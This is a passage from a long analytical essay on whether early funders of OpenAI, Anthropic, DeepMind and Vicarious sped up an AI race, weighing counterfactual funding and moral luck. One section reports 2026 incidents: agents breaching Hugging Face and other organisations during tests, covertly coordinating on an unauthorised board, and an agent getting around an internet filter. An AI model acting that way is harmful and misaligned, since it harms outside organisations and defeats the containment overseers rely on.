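|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Karnofsky | People will not let AI act for them until they are very confident that it is safe | Companies sell AI agents that act for users, and warn that they make mistakes |
| February 2016 | Sutskever | Huge computing clusters help but matter less than ideas | Within about a year OpenAI decided that AGI would need vast computing power |
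| January 2018 | Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla | Only Tesla could bring OpenAI money on Google's scale within a decade, and ties to firms like Apple or Amazon would fail | Microsoft funded OpenAI from 2019, and Amazon later funded Anthropic |
| January 2018 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI co-founder | OpenAI was on course to solve safety "in broad strokes" within three years | Nobody had solved it by 2021 |
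| 2018 | Tallinn | The plan of AGI start-ups, to turn basic research into a commercial advantage, "almost never works" | OpenAI and Anthropic both made it work |
| December 2018 | Musk | OpenAI needed billions a year immediately or should "forget it" | OpenAI built GPT-3 by 2020, after Microsoft had promised $1 billion |

Musk's pessimism should be discounted. He had tried to take control of OpenAI and wanted it to join Tesla, so calling it hopeless helped his case. He also allowed that a dramatic change in resources could save it, and Microsoft provided one. OpenAI had its own reasons for publishing these emails. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported on their release after Musk sued. Emails released in response to a lawsuit will contain more of the other side's mistakes than a random sample would.

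Karpathy's email is the best example of why the selection of quotations matters. He misjudged where the money would come from, but he also wrote that computing power would be necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient", which describes the next five years of the field fairly well. A hostile reader could quote the line about Tesla, while an admirer could quote the line about computing from the same email.

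Tallinn had no such motive for his prediction, which he made in public. In a conference interview (transcribed in Tallinn and Labenz, 2018), he said that the most capable AI groups were in universities or in protected corners of rich companies. He added that an organisation that pursues both profit and the good of the world will not be great at either. The first remark suggests that he would have given any AI start-up poor odds. The second is an objection that applies to Anthropic, whose Series A he led three years later.

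### What each group knew

The record allows different answers for different claims. The table gives a rough status for each at the time of three funding decisions.

| Claim | OpenAI's launch, 2015 | Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | Anthropic's Series A, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Minority view, well known to these funders | Minority view that many researchers took seriously | The stated reason for the company |
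| A new lab might feed a race | Minority view, mostly about states or unnamed teams | A public charge against OpenAI, which others disputed | Familiar to anyone who had followed OpenAI |
| This lab would become a leader | The founders' ambition | Open to serious doubt | Possible, but against the usual odds |
| It would lead by the early 2020s | Apparently nobody's forecast | Apparently nobody's forecast | Apparently nobody's forecast |

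Funders who gave money because advanced AI was dangerous already knew about the danger. OpenAI's founders also expected competition, since they intended it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he would like another organisation to get there before Google. Musk wrote the following February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". They expected a contest but disputed or overlooked the claim that it would make both sides less careful. By 2017 a funder could have found that claim in an afternoon.

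The early warnings also described a different race from the one that happened. Shulman, Armstrong, Bostrom and Hoffman all feared a contest for a single decisive machine. None of them described the current race, in which several labs lead at once and sell similar products to the same customers. This excuses funders less than it seems to, because courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and don't require anyone to have predicted the exact route. Rival labs spending less time on safety is the kind of harm that the 2013 model describes.

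It was much harder to know whether a particular lab would lead. In 2018, people who had worked inside OpenAI disagreed about whether it would survive. An investor considering Anthropic in 2021 could weigh Tallinn's low estimate for start-ups against the experience of Anthropic's founders, who had built GPT-3, and a fair range for the company's chances would have been wide. The timing was even harder to predict. In December 2018 Altman hoped to have "a good dialogue bot" the next year, but ChatGPT arrived almost four years after he said so, and most surveyed researchers had timelines of decades.

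An early funder of Anthropic can fairly say that nobody could have been confident the small lab would be among the leaders within a few years. That uncertainty lowers the harm a careful person would have expected from the money. But it lowers the expected good by a similar amount, because a lab that stays far behind its rivals has little chance of persuading them to be more cautious. Someone who backed Anthropic so that it could set an example for the leading labs was already counting on it to come close to them.

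## Estimating what the money changed and what the result is so far

Even a funder who foresaw a race did not hasten it if someone else would have funded the same lab at the same time. To estimate a funder's counterfactual impact, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe. The estimate will always be partly a guess, but using a formula at least requires people to state their guesses.

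The funder's expected effect on the speed of AI development is the chance that nobody would have replaced the money, multiplied by the delay the lab would then have suffered. If there was a 10% chance that nobody else would have paid, and the lab would then have lost six months, the funder sped the lab up by an expected 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

| Chance that nobody would have replaced the money | Three-month delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
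|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 months | 0.06 months | 0.24 months |
| 10% | 0.3 months | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 1.5 months | 3 months | 12 months |

The answer is proportional to each input. If an admirer puts the chance at 1% and a critic puts it at 50%, their answers will differ by a factor of fifty, even if they agree about the delay.

A delay to one lab would also delay the whole field by less, because its rivals carry on. If a quarter of the lab's lost time carried over to the field, an 18-day delay to the lab would delay the field by under five days. That smaller figure is the relevant one for blaming a funder for speeding up AI as a whole, not just Anthropic.

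### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best public argument about replacement took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. A participant asked what Open Philanthropy had done with the board seat that came with its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, was one of the people who answered. His profile on a mirror of the forum lists his comments.

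Moskovitz wrote that he had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked with Karnofsky, and he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". This is easy to accept, since OpenAI had launched fifteen months before the grant. An anonymous participant replied that critics mostly don't claim otherwise, but think that without the grant OpenAI would have had less money or taken a worse deal, and so moved more slowly.

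Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm and raised money from investors before 2019. Alternatively, the other early donors might have given more. An earlier for-profit arm might have brought in the large sums from investors sooner, in which case the grant slowed OpenAI down. He hoped it had, and was "quite skeptical" that the grant had added to the acceleration.

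The formula can handle this if the delay can be negative. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the grant postponed the investors' money and slowed OpenAI by three months, a 20% chance that other donors would have filled the gap, and a 20% chance that OpenAI would have been six months slower without the grant. The expected acceleration is −1.8 + 0 + 1.2 = −0.6 months, a slight slowdown. If the 60% and the last 20% are swapped, the grant sped OpenAI up by an expected three months. These numbers are invented, and the public record doesn't establish the real values well enough to rule out either a speedup or a slowdown.

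Another participant thought that money mattered more than Moskovitz suggested, because frontier research is messy. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a model so impressive that investors rush in. The chance that 30 draws all fail is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so $30 million buys about a 26% chance of at least one such model. How much that adds to OpenAI's chances depends on how many draws it could already afford.

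| Other money available | Chance of a winning ball without the grant | Chance with the grant | What the grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26 percentage points |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | About 0.001 percentage points |

The participant who proposed the urn accepted the last row. He said the grant would matter little if OpenAI had access to far more than $30 million. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI did, at least in theory, because its original backers had promised up to $1 billion. So the two agree about the arithmetic and disagree partly about whether the promised money would have arrived.

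Most of the pledged money never arrived. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* reports, from tax filings, that donors gave OpenAI's non-profit $133.2 million from its founding through 2021, most of it before 2019. Without the $30 million grant, the total is about $103 million, which puts OpenAI close to the middle row of the table. At that level, the urn model attributes about 9.2 percentage points to the grant. If there was an even chance that someone would have replaced the grant, the figure halves.

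Accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that money was even tighter. Musk gave about $38 million, and AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings* dates his giving from December 2015 to May 2017, so he stopped about two months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI then ran "on a shoestring". OpenAI wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which names Moskovitz's foundation among the major donors. If that total includes the grant's $10 million instalment for the year, the grant supplied about a fifth of it.

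Altman had a reason to stress how poor OpenAI was, because the shortage helped justify the for-profit arm that Musk was suing over. OpenAI made the same case to California's attorney general in 2025, writing that its founders had at first expected donations to be enough. Still, the missing $50 million is hard to dismiss. A donor who thought in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions a year, as Musk did, had little reason to give another $30 million.

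Other donors would therefore probably not have filled the gap. Investors might have, and Moskovitz thought this most likely, but someone would have had to back OpenAI a year or so before Microsoft did, on weaker results. He saw no great obstacle to that. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI research lab, he had watched several funding rounds, which took "someone getting excited about the story" and some smaller milestones along the way. Less money would have meant only a lower valuation at the next round. The urn model has no smaller milestones. A lab either draws the winning ball or has nothing to show, and a lab that runs out of money just before a win stays poor.

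Real research is probably somewhere in between, since a half-successful model both teaches the researchers something and impresses an investor, and that favours Moskovitz. But he is defending his own grant years later, using messages that outsiders have not seen. His "effectively 0%" is a fair answer about whether OpenAI would have existed, but the funding shortfall means the grant could have changed how fast it moved by some months in either direction.

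In the same exchange, the anonymous participant asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could raise the same sum on better terms. Moskovitz said that young companies commonly give seats to their large backers, and that Altman had treated the seat more as an invitation than a sale. His answer weakens the inference that OpenAI gave up the seat because it was short of money. But if OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy for some reason other than its money, another donor's $30 million would not have been a full replacement.

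### Money that displaces other money

Tallinn based his investment strategy on the idea of replacement. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* quotes him in 2023 as wanting "to displace money that doesn't care". He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he invests to have a voice in the company, and that he stays a small investor because he tries not to speed it up.

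Investing to keep out careless investors works only if the lab raises a fixed amount, so that each dollar from Tallinn replaces a dollar from somebody else. If the founders accept both, the round gets bigger and his money adds to the careless investors' money. Tallinn also says that venture capital would have funded Anthropic if he had not. The more certain that is, the less his investment accelerated anything. But a venture fund that loses its place in one lab can still put its cash into another AI company, so the strategy may keep a careless investor out of Anthropic and leave the industry as a whole with more money than before.

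Replacing another investor with one who cares about safety changes something only if the company listens, and Tallinn's account of that has grown gloomier. In 2021 he argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries, rather than taking one himself. In 2023 he told Semafor that he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in frontier training, and that "Plan A failed". By 2026, when Hsu asked whether he had helped to persuade Anthropic to hold back its Mythos model, Tallinn said not directly. He said that each stakeholder has had less of a voice as the company has grown, and that events move too fast for someone who does not live nearby to follow.

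The argument that the money would have been replaced covers only the cash, but a funder's name can also attract recruits. In another discussion on the forum, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the $30 million was unimportant compared with the work of the effective altruists who joined OpenAI. He guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and said his guess was higher than most. He did not think the grant was the reason most of them were at OpenAI, and he thought their presence was probably good on balance.

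If the grant accounts for 5% of that effect, applying the formula to his guess gives a speed-up of between nine days and almost two months. That is as large as many plausible estimates for the money itself. An anonymous venture fund would not have had the same effect, because few engineers choose an employer based on a venture fund's view of human extinction. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues more broadly that people worried about safety sped up AI by joining the labs. If so, a funder's endorsement may have done more harm than its money. The defence is that the same recruits also made the labs more careful, and nobody has a good way to weigh these effects against each other. One participant in the discussion thought it would be an amazingly good trade to speed up the race by 0.001% if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment, the work of making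 AI systems do what people intend. Another felt that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh that gain, but admitted that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

### If I don't, someone else will

Philosophers have studied arguments like the displacement argument for fifty years. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the work should not happen but reasons that somebody just as able would do it anyway. Glover takes this reasoning seriously, but asks whether the outcome really is the same once we include side effects, such as what a respected scientist's example makes other scientists feel free to do. The point about recruits is a specific case of this.

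Glover also asks what happens when many people use such arguments at once. In his example, a hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, every bandit has harmed someone. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover thinks it absurd that the bandits should escape blame by spreading the harm around. A funder who brought the race forward by 18 days can't dismiss that as too small to count, because thirty such funders would together bring it forward by about a year and a half.

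The bandits' contributions add up, however small. Replacement is harder to judge, because each funder's difference may be zero. Suppose a lab needs $100 million and two investors each offer the full amount. Each can truthfully say that the lab would have opened without them, but it would not have opened if both had refused. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers a case like Talbert's, in which two assassins shoot someone and either bullet alone would have killed. He concludes that an act can be wrong, even if it makes nobody worse off, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The group that does the harm is the smallest one such that, if all its members had acted differently, the harm would not have happened.

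Under Parfit's principle, none of the five investors named in Anthropic's Series A can be excused on the grounds that the other four would have provided the money. But Tallinn's excuse relies on venture funds that never invested. If he is right about them, Anthropic would have had its money even if all five had refused, so the five together made no difference to its existence. It is odd to count those funds among the people who caused the harm, since they did not act. So Parfit's principle does not settle the case against Tallinn. The question becomes whether all five investors were replaceable, not just one of them, and that is harder to claim about 2021 than about 2023.

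The principle also requires that harm occurred. If Anthropic has made the race safer, then by the same reasoning the five funders can share the credit, even though each was replaceable.

Another of Parfit's cases supports the people who take replacement seriously. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. I could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people by going elsewhere. If I claim a quarter of the hundred lives as my share, I will stay and the ten will die. Parfit says I should go. By the same reasoning, funders should not credit or blame themselves in proportion to their share of a round. This also makes the displacement argument count against a donor. If other people would have paid for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's $30 million could have gone to safety research that had no other backer,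 unless the board seat was worth more. An investor loses less this way, since he may get back a multiple of his money, which he can then give away.

### The result so far

Judging the early funders by results means asking both what their money changed and whether what it changed has gone well. By the end of 2026 there was serious evidence of harm and some evidence of restraint, and several events were evidence of both.

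The worst incidents came in the summer. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in its August paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic, which was founded to be the careful lab, disclosed a similar kind of mistake. Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

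These incidents show that leading labs run systems they cannot reliably contain. They are weaker evidence about the effects of competition, since a lab without rivals could also configure a test badly. Competition would be expected to make labs cut testing short, but these incidents happened during testing. It may explain why the labs were testing such capable agents before they had better containment. A few months earlier, Tallinn told Hsu that leading companies were in a "cutthroat" race in which any lab with something capable to show had to publish it quickly to attract revenue and investment. He put spending on AI infrastructure and training at about $1 trillion a year and spending on safety at less than $1 billion, but warned that it is hard to decide what counts as safety.

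OpenAI's response to the incidents can support either side. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September an agent in a training run got around the filter that kept it off the internet, and OpenAI said that it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set in internal tests. People who blame the funders can say that nobody stopped until things got this bad, while people who admire them can say that a company in a commercial race did stop, to its own disadvantage.

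Anthropic's early funders hoped that rivals would copy a careful lab, and two events of 2026 bear on that hope. When Anthropic held back Mythos in the spring, Tallinn told Hsu that such restraint might relieve the pressure on everyone else. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. A pledge is easy to make, and it will take a year or two to see whether the evaluators can stop anything. But a rival did copy a safety commitment within days, which is the kind of influence the funders said they wanted their money to have.

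The labs' commercial behaviour fits that story less well. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that in June both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, and in the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. *Will Anthropic's $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (Irish Times, 2026) raised the worry that investors' demands would conflict with the safety warnings. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without proper safeguards, NDTV Profit noted, and investors still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

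Moskovitz does not seem to like the result. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), posted the day the shares began trading, reposts a New York Times article reporting Moskovitz's worry that Anthropic, and AI generally, was advancing too quickly for society to control. This does not contradict what he wrote about the 2017 grant, since a person can think that the race is going badly and that his own money did nothing to speed it up.

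### Why the verdict may change sign

Opinion about the March 2017 grant has already shifted with the news, although nothing about the original decision has changed. In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years, and a participant in the forum discussion wrote that the grant had proved worthwhile. Another objected that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year, so 20% of the 2023 amount would be a tiny share of the total by 2027. That November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and for a day or so the board's safety-minded members looked powerful. One participant felt "a sense of doom" about how the decision would play out, and saw a substantial chance that it was a major blunder and some chance that it was one of the best decisions ever made. Another comment, dated 18 November, described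 it as still seeming a good bet. Altman returned within the week.

Tallinn's view of his own investment has moved in a similar way. He had mixed feelings when he made it. In 2023 he called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but added that he was not sure anyone should be doing such work. In 2026 he found its handling of Mythos encouraging. He has known the founders for years and followed the company closely. If he can't decide whether the investment has done more good than harm, an outsider who decides after a single good or bad month is probably reacting to the news.

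An interim result is also distorted in two opposite ways. It includes the products, the salaries and the $15.6 billion but leaves out most of the possible harm, because the disaster that the funders feared would come later, if at all. It also leaves out any accidents that careful labs prevented, since nobody can identify them, while breaches are widely known. It isn't obvious which distortion is bigger.

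Even the final outcome will not show how much a funder contributed to it. If AI turns out well, Anthropic may have made a disaster less likely, or it may have made one more likely and everyone was lucky. People will see only one history and will have to estimate the alternative from the same uncertain inputs as before. The multiplication by replacement will also still apply, so a terrible outcome that a funder hastened by 18 days would mostly not be that funder's doing.

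For now, a judge can state the verdict as a conditional, as Nagel describes. If rivals keep copying Anthropic's safeguards and those safeguards hold, its early investors contributed to a good outcome, by an amount that depends on how replaceable they were. If the safeguards give way to competition, the same investors helped add a strong competitor to a race they had been warned about. Anyone who wants a single verdict before the outcome is known has to give each possibility a probability. That verdict would be a forecast made in 2026, with better evidence than the funders had in 2021 but much the same kind of uncertainty.

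## DeepMind and Vicarious: similar bets with different results

Nobody can rerun the AI race without a particular investor, but two early companies allow a rough comparison. DeepMind in London and Vicarious in California were both founded in 2010 to build machines with general intelligence, and some of the same investors bought shares in both. DeepMind became a leading lab, and critics often begin the story of the race with it. Vicarious ended up selling warehouse robots, and nobody seems to blame its backers. If the two bets were equally reasonable and the investors equally careful, the difference in blame comes only from resultant luck.

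### Who paid for which lab

Company filings show who owned DeepMind when Google agreed to buy it in January 2014. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, or 27.4%. The three founders together held 30.7%, but none of them held as much as Founders Fund. Musk held 3.1%, worth about $18 million at the reported price of $600 million. Tallinn, whose fund joined only the second and third rounds, has publicly corrected the impression that he and Thiel funded DeepMind from the start.

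Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix founded Vicarious in February 2010, according to FinSMEs' *Vicarious Raises $15M in Series A Financing* (2012). It launched a year later with money from Founders Fund, Moskovitz and others. The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012) reported that Founders Fund had led that round and that Moskovitz was now joining the board. His firm Good Ventures led the $15 million Series A in August 2012. Good Ventures was a for-profit company that promised to donate all its earnings to its charitable foundation (Good Ventures, 2012), so Moskovitz bought shares intending to give away the profit.

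| Funder | DeepMind | Vicarious |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel) | From 2010; 27.4% at the sale | Led the early round; joined the 2012 Series A |
| Musk | 3.1% at the sale | Joined the $40 million round of March 2014 |
| Tallinn | From 2011; about 1% at the sale | No reported stake |
| Moskovitz | No reported stake | From 2011; led the 2012 Series A and joined the board |

Founders Fund and Musk are the most useful cases because each backed both labs. When two different investors are compared, one may have been more careful than the other. A single investor's character and general outlook stay much the same across both bets, which leaves the information available each time and the result to compare.

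### Why Thiel, Musk and Tallinn invested

Thiel met DeepMind's founders through people who feared the technology, according to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the story from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Shane Legg, one of the founders, took Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose essays had alarmed Tallinn. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel. So Thiel could easily have heard the case against building such machines, though the introduction doesn't prove that he did.

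His reported motive was different. According to *Book review*, a 2026 post about the same book, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, which seems right.

The displacement argument, that someone else would have invested anyway, is weakest for Thiel, because he invested on the grounds that hardly anyone else would. He never seems to have made the argument himself. Hassabis has called him DeepMind's first major investor and says he had to talk Thiel out of moving the company to Silicon Valley.

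In a CNBC interview in June 2014, Musk said that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on artificial intelligence, which he thought might turn out to be dangerous, and not to make a return. He said this after investing in both labs but before anybody knew how either would fare, so it is better evidence of his motives than anything he has said since he fell out with OpenAI. It does not establish what he thought when he first bought DeepMind shares.

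Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reports that investing early in DeepMind was what first made both Musk and Tallinn afraid of AI. For Tallinn this must be wrong. He told Newsweek that Yudkowsky's essays convinced him in 2009 and that he invested in DeepMind in 2011, and his published exchange with Karnofsky from the spring of 2011 confirms that he already gave AI disaster double-digit odds. For Musk it may be right. If so, he invested in DeepMind knowing little about the danger and in Vicarious knowing much more, yet DeepMind is the investment that people might hold against him.

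### The ethics board

Tallinn wanted access to the research and "a voice of concern from the inside". The sale to Google gave him his best chance to use that voice. He took part in the discussions that led Google to promise an ethics board as a condition of the purchase. He now says the board "ultimately failed", though the promise felt like progress at the time.

Outsiders knew little about the board even then. In 2017 The Guardian reported that the public had learned of it only from a leak, after which senior people at DeepMind confirmed that it existed and cited it as evidence that the company took ethics seriously. But three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed, or whether it had ever met. In 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Google DeepMind wrote in Transformer that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon with no restrictions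 on killer robots or mass surveillance, and called the lab an experiment in responsible corporate governance that had "finally failed".

An investor could have foreseen much of this in January 2014. Shareholders have the most influence over a sale before they agree to it. Once Google owned the shares, the former holders had no vote, no information rights and no easy way to complain if the ethics board never met. A careful investor would have asked before the sale who could enforce the promise of a board and whether its members' names would be public.

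That doesn't make the attempt foolish. DeepMind was short of money, Facebook was also interested, and the founders held a majority on the board, so a 1% shareholder could not have stopped the sale. Tallinn gave up little by asking for an ethics board, and the request might have worked. The episode counts more heavily against his general strategy. If a small stake gives a worried investor influence only until the company finds a rich buyer, the investor loses it just as the company gains the means to become dangerous.

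Thiel's decision to stop funding DeepMind may have mattered as much as his decision to start. *Book review* links the company's sale to increasingly uncomfortable funding constraints and adds that Hassabis disliked spending his time raising money. With more money from Founders Fund, DeepMind might have stayed independent for longer, and distrust of Google's ownership was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. Thiel's decision not to invest more may therefore have contributed to the race. Critics who think the funders should never have invested have to account for that possibility, although nobody can say whether Thiel's money would have been enough.

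### What became of Vicarious

Vicarious was no less ambitious. The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014) explained that it wanted to build a program that could think like a person by reproducing in software the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, language and mathematics. In 2012 a member of LessWrong, a forum where many readers worried about advanced AI, posted the news of the Series A under the title *[LINK] Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*. Xconomy's *Vicarious Receives $15,000,000 Series A Round* notes that George said that year that products were still several years off. When Musk and Mark Zuckerberg invested in March 2014, SiliconANGLE's *Two tech giants and a popular actor aim to translate computer* (2014) described their round as a smaller version of Google's purchase of DeepMind.

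People who followed the field closely still took Vicarious seriously three years later. When Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its grant to OpenAI, it said it wanted to work closely with companies that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It wrote that Vicarious might fit too, but that it couldn't be confident because Vicarious published much less about its research. Moskovitz had joined the Vicarious board in 2012, but he may have had to keep what he learned there confidential.

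Vicarious raised a total of $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos and Samsung, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). By then it rented out robots that picked and packed goods in warehouses. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought it for an undisclosed sum. Phoenix and most of the team went to Intrinsic, but Intrinsic announced that George and a smaller group would join DeepMind's research team. Both companies therefore ended up under Alphabet, and DeepMind, which had outgrown Vicarious, gained a few of the people Moskovitz and Thiel had funded there.

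### What the money changed, before and after the result

The charge of feeding a race applies at least as well to a backer of Vicarious in 2011 or 2012 as to a backer of DeepMind. When Thiel first invested in DeepMind, it had no obvious rival that was openly trying to build general AI. Founders Fund then invested in Vicarious, a possible competitor to a lab it already partly owned. A shared owner might calm a race, since it gains little when one of its companies beats the other, but Founders Fund couldn't have made the two labs cooperate because DeepMind's founders could outvote the fund's representative on their board.

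The formula for counterfactual impact shows how the verdicts on the two labs' investors then diverge. Suppose each lab had an investor whose money had a 50% chance of going unreplaced, and that without it the lab would have lost a year. If a quarter of a leading lab's delay carries over to the whole field, an investor in a lab that becomes a leader speeds the field up by 0.5 × 12 × 0.25 = 1.5 months, or about 46 days. An investor in a lab that never matters doesn't speed it up at all. In 2011 nobody knew which lab would become a leader, so an ex ante estimate multiplies the 46 days by the chance that the lab would lead.

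| When and how we judge | DeepMind investor | Vicarious investor |
|---|---|---|
| In 2011, with a 5% chance that each lab would lead | 2.3 days | 2.3 days |
| In 2011, with chances of 10% and 2% | 4.6 days | 0.9 days |
| Now, knowing what happened | 46 days | 0 days |

The table's inputs are invented, and the sign could be wrong for the later DeepMind rounds, because Google and Facebook both wanted the company, and with less money it might have sold sooner and grown faster. The table still shows that the argument about luck applies to the gap between the top and bottom rows.

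Someone who rejects resultant moral luck judges by the top row or the middle one. Rosebury would ask what Thiel knew when he made each decision and how hard he had looked into it. If the answers match, Thiel deserves the same blame or praise for both, and a critic who condemns him for DeepMind has to condemn him equally for Vicarious. Zimmerman would accept that Thiel has more to answer for at DeepMind, since something came of it, but would deny that he is more to blame.

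A defender of moral luck can use the bottom row to judge some investors, but not all. On Otsuka's account, if Thiel ignored a danger he ought to have looked into, he is more blameworthy for DeepMind than for Vicarious, although he was equally careless both times. If he was careful, the result adds no blame. Nagel would go further, and might say that even a careful DeepMind investor's gamble could be judged only after its outcome was known. He would then have to say that the careful Vicarious investor, who made the same gamble, has escaped any such judgment because the method didn't work or the right buyer never appeared. Kneer and Machery's experiments suggest that many people will find this hard to accept when they compare the two investors.

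### How well the pair matches

This reasoning assumes that the two bets were alike, and DeepMind's critics could say that they weren't. But any difference that an investor couldn't have seen at the time is part of the luck, so it doesn't help the critics.

The two companies used different methods from the start. Vicarious relied on its own design, the Recursive Cortical Network, based on principles drawn from the brain. Google DeepMind says that its founders combined machine learning with neuroscience, mathematics and other fields, and that the lab pioneered deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns by trial and error. Researchers later favored large neural networks trained with enormous computing power. An investor in early 2011 had little reason to expect that, since the results that convinced most researchers came in 2012. By March 2014 the evidence had changed,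 partly because Google had bought DeepMind. The two companies are therefore a fairly good match for judging the decisions of 2010 to 2012, but a poor one for judging Musk's investment in Vicarious, which he made when DeepMind's approach already looked stronger.

Talent is harder to assess because fame distorts how people judge it. Hassabis looks like an obvious winner partly because we know DeepMind succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, owned 13,126 DeepMind shares, which suggests that at least one excellent judge thought well of the lab, but most investors in 2010 could not have drawn on that kind of expertise.

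Investors could see early on that Vicarious was secretive. A lab that publishes little gives its rivals less to copy, so it probably does less to speed up a race. But it also gives outside donors less to check and has less chance of teaching other labs to be careful. An investor who chose Vicarious for its secrecy could claim some credit, but there is no sign that anyone chose it for that reason.

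Google's support may have made the largest difference, and it came after the early investors had put in their money. Pulse Nigeria reports that DeepMind grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500 under Google, and it lost £54.3 million in 2015 alone. At that rate, all the money Vicarious ever raised would have lasted about three years. If a large company had bought Vicarious in 2014 and spent as freely on it, Vicarious might also have become a leader, though its method might have failed however much was spent.

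A single pair also can't show much about luck in general, because people noticed it after the fact. A proper test would cover every lab that aimed at general AI between 2010 and 2014, along with all of its backers. Such a list would raise a further difficulty for Founders Fund, because venture firms expect most of their companies to fail and a few to succeed enormously. If each lab had a 5% chance of leading, a firm that backed ten would have a 40% chance of having helped to create a leader. A firm that backs several labs can't plausibly call it a fluke when one succeeds, since it planned for that. Rosebury could then judge the policy of backing such labs, regardless of which ones succeeded.

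Of the two labs, Tallinn had a stake only in DeepMind and Moskovitz only in Vicarious. Tallinn knew the danger well and held 1% of a company that others had already launched. Moskovitz invested at an earlier stage, led Vicarious's Series A and joined its board. There is little public record of what he thought of the danger in 2012, but that doesn't show he was careless. Still, a critic who faults Tallinn for DeepMind on the evidence of the time has to ask the same questions about Moskovitz and Vicarious, and so far hardly anyone has.

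## OpenAI: Musk's gifts and Open Philanthropy's grant

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding OpenAI in March 2017, when nobody knew how the lab would turn out. Elon Musk gave a long account of his in court in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and he was suing it. The 2017 document is better evidence of a funder's original reasons, although Open Philanthropy also had an audience to please, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before it was published.

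### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Under the proposal, Holden Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant rested on this partnership, although it thought the money would probably do some good too.

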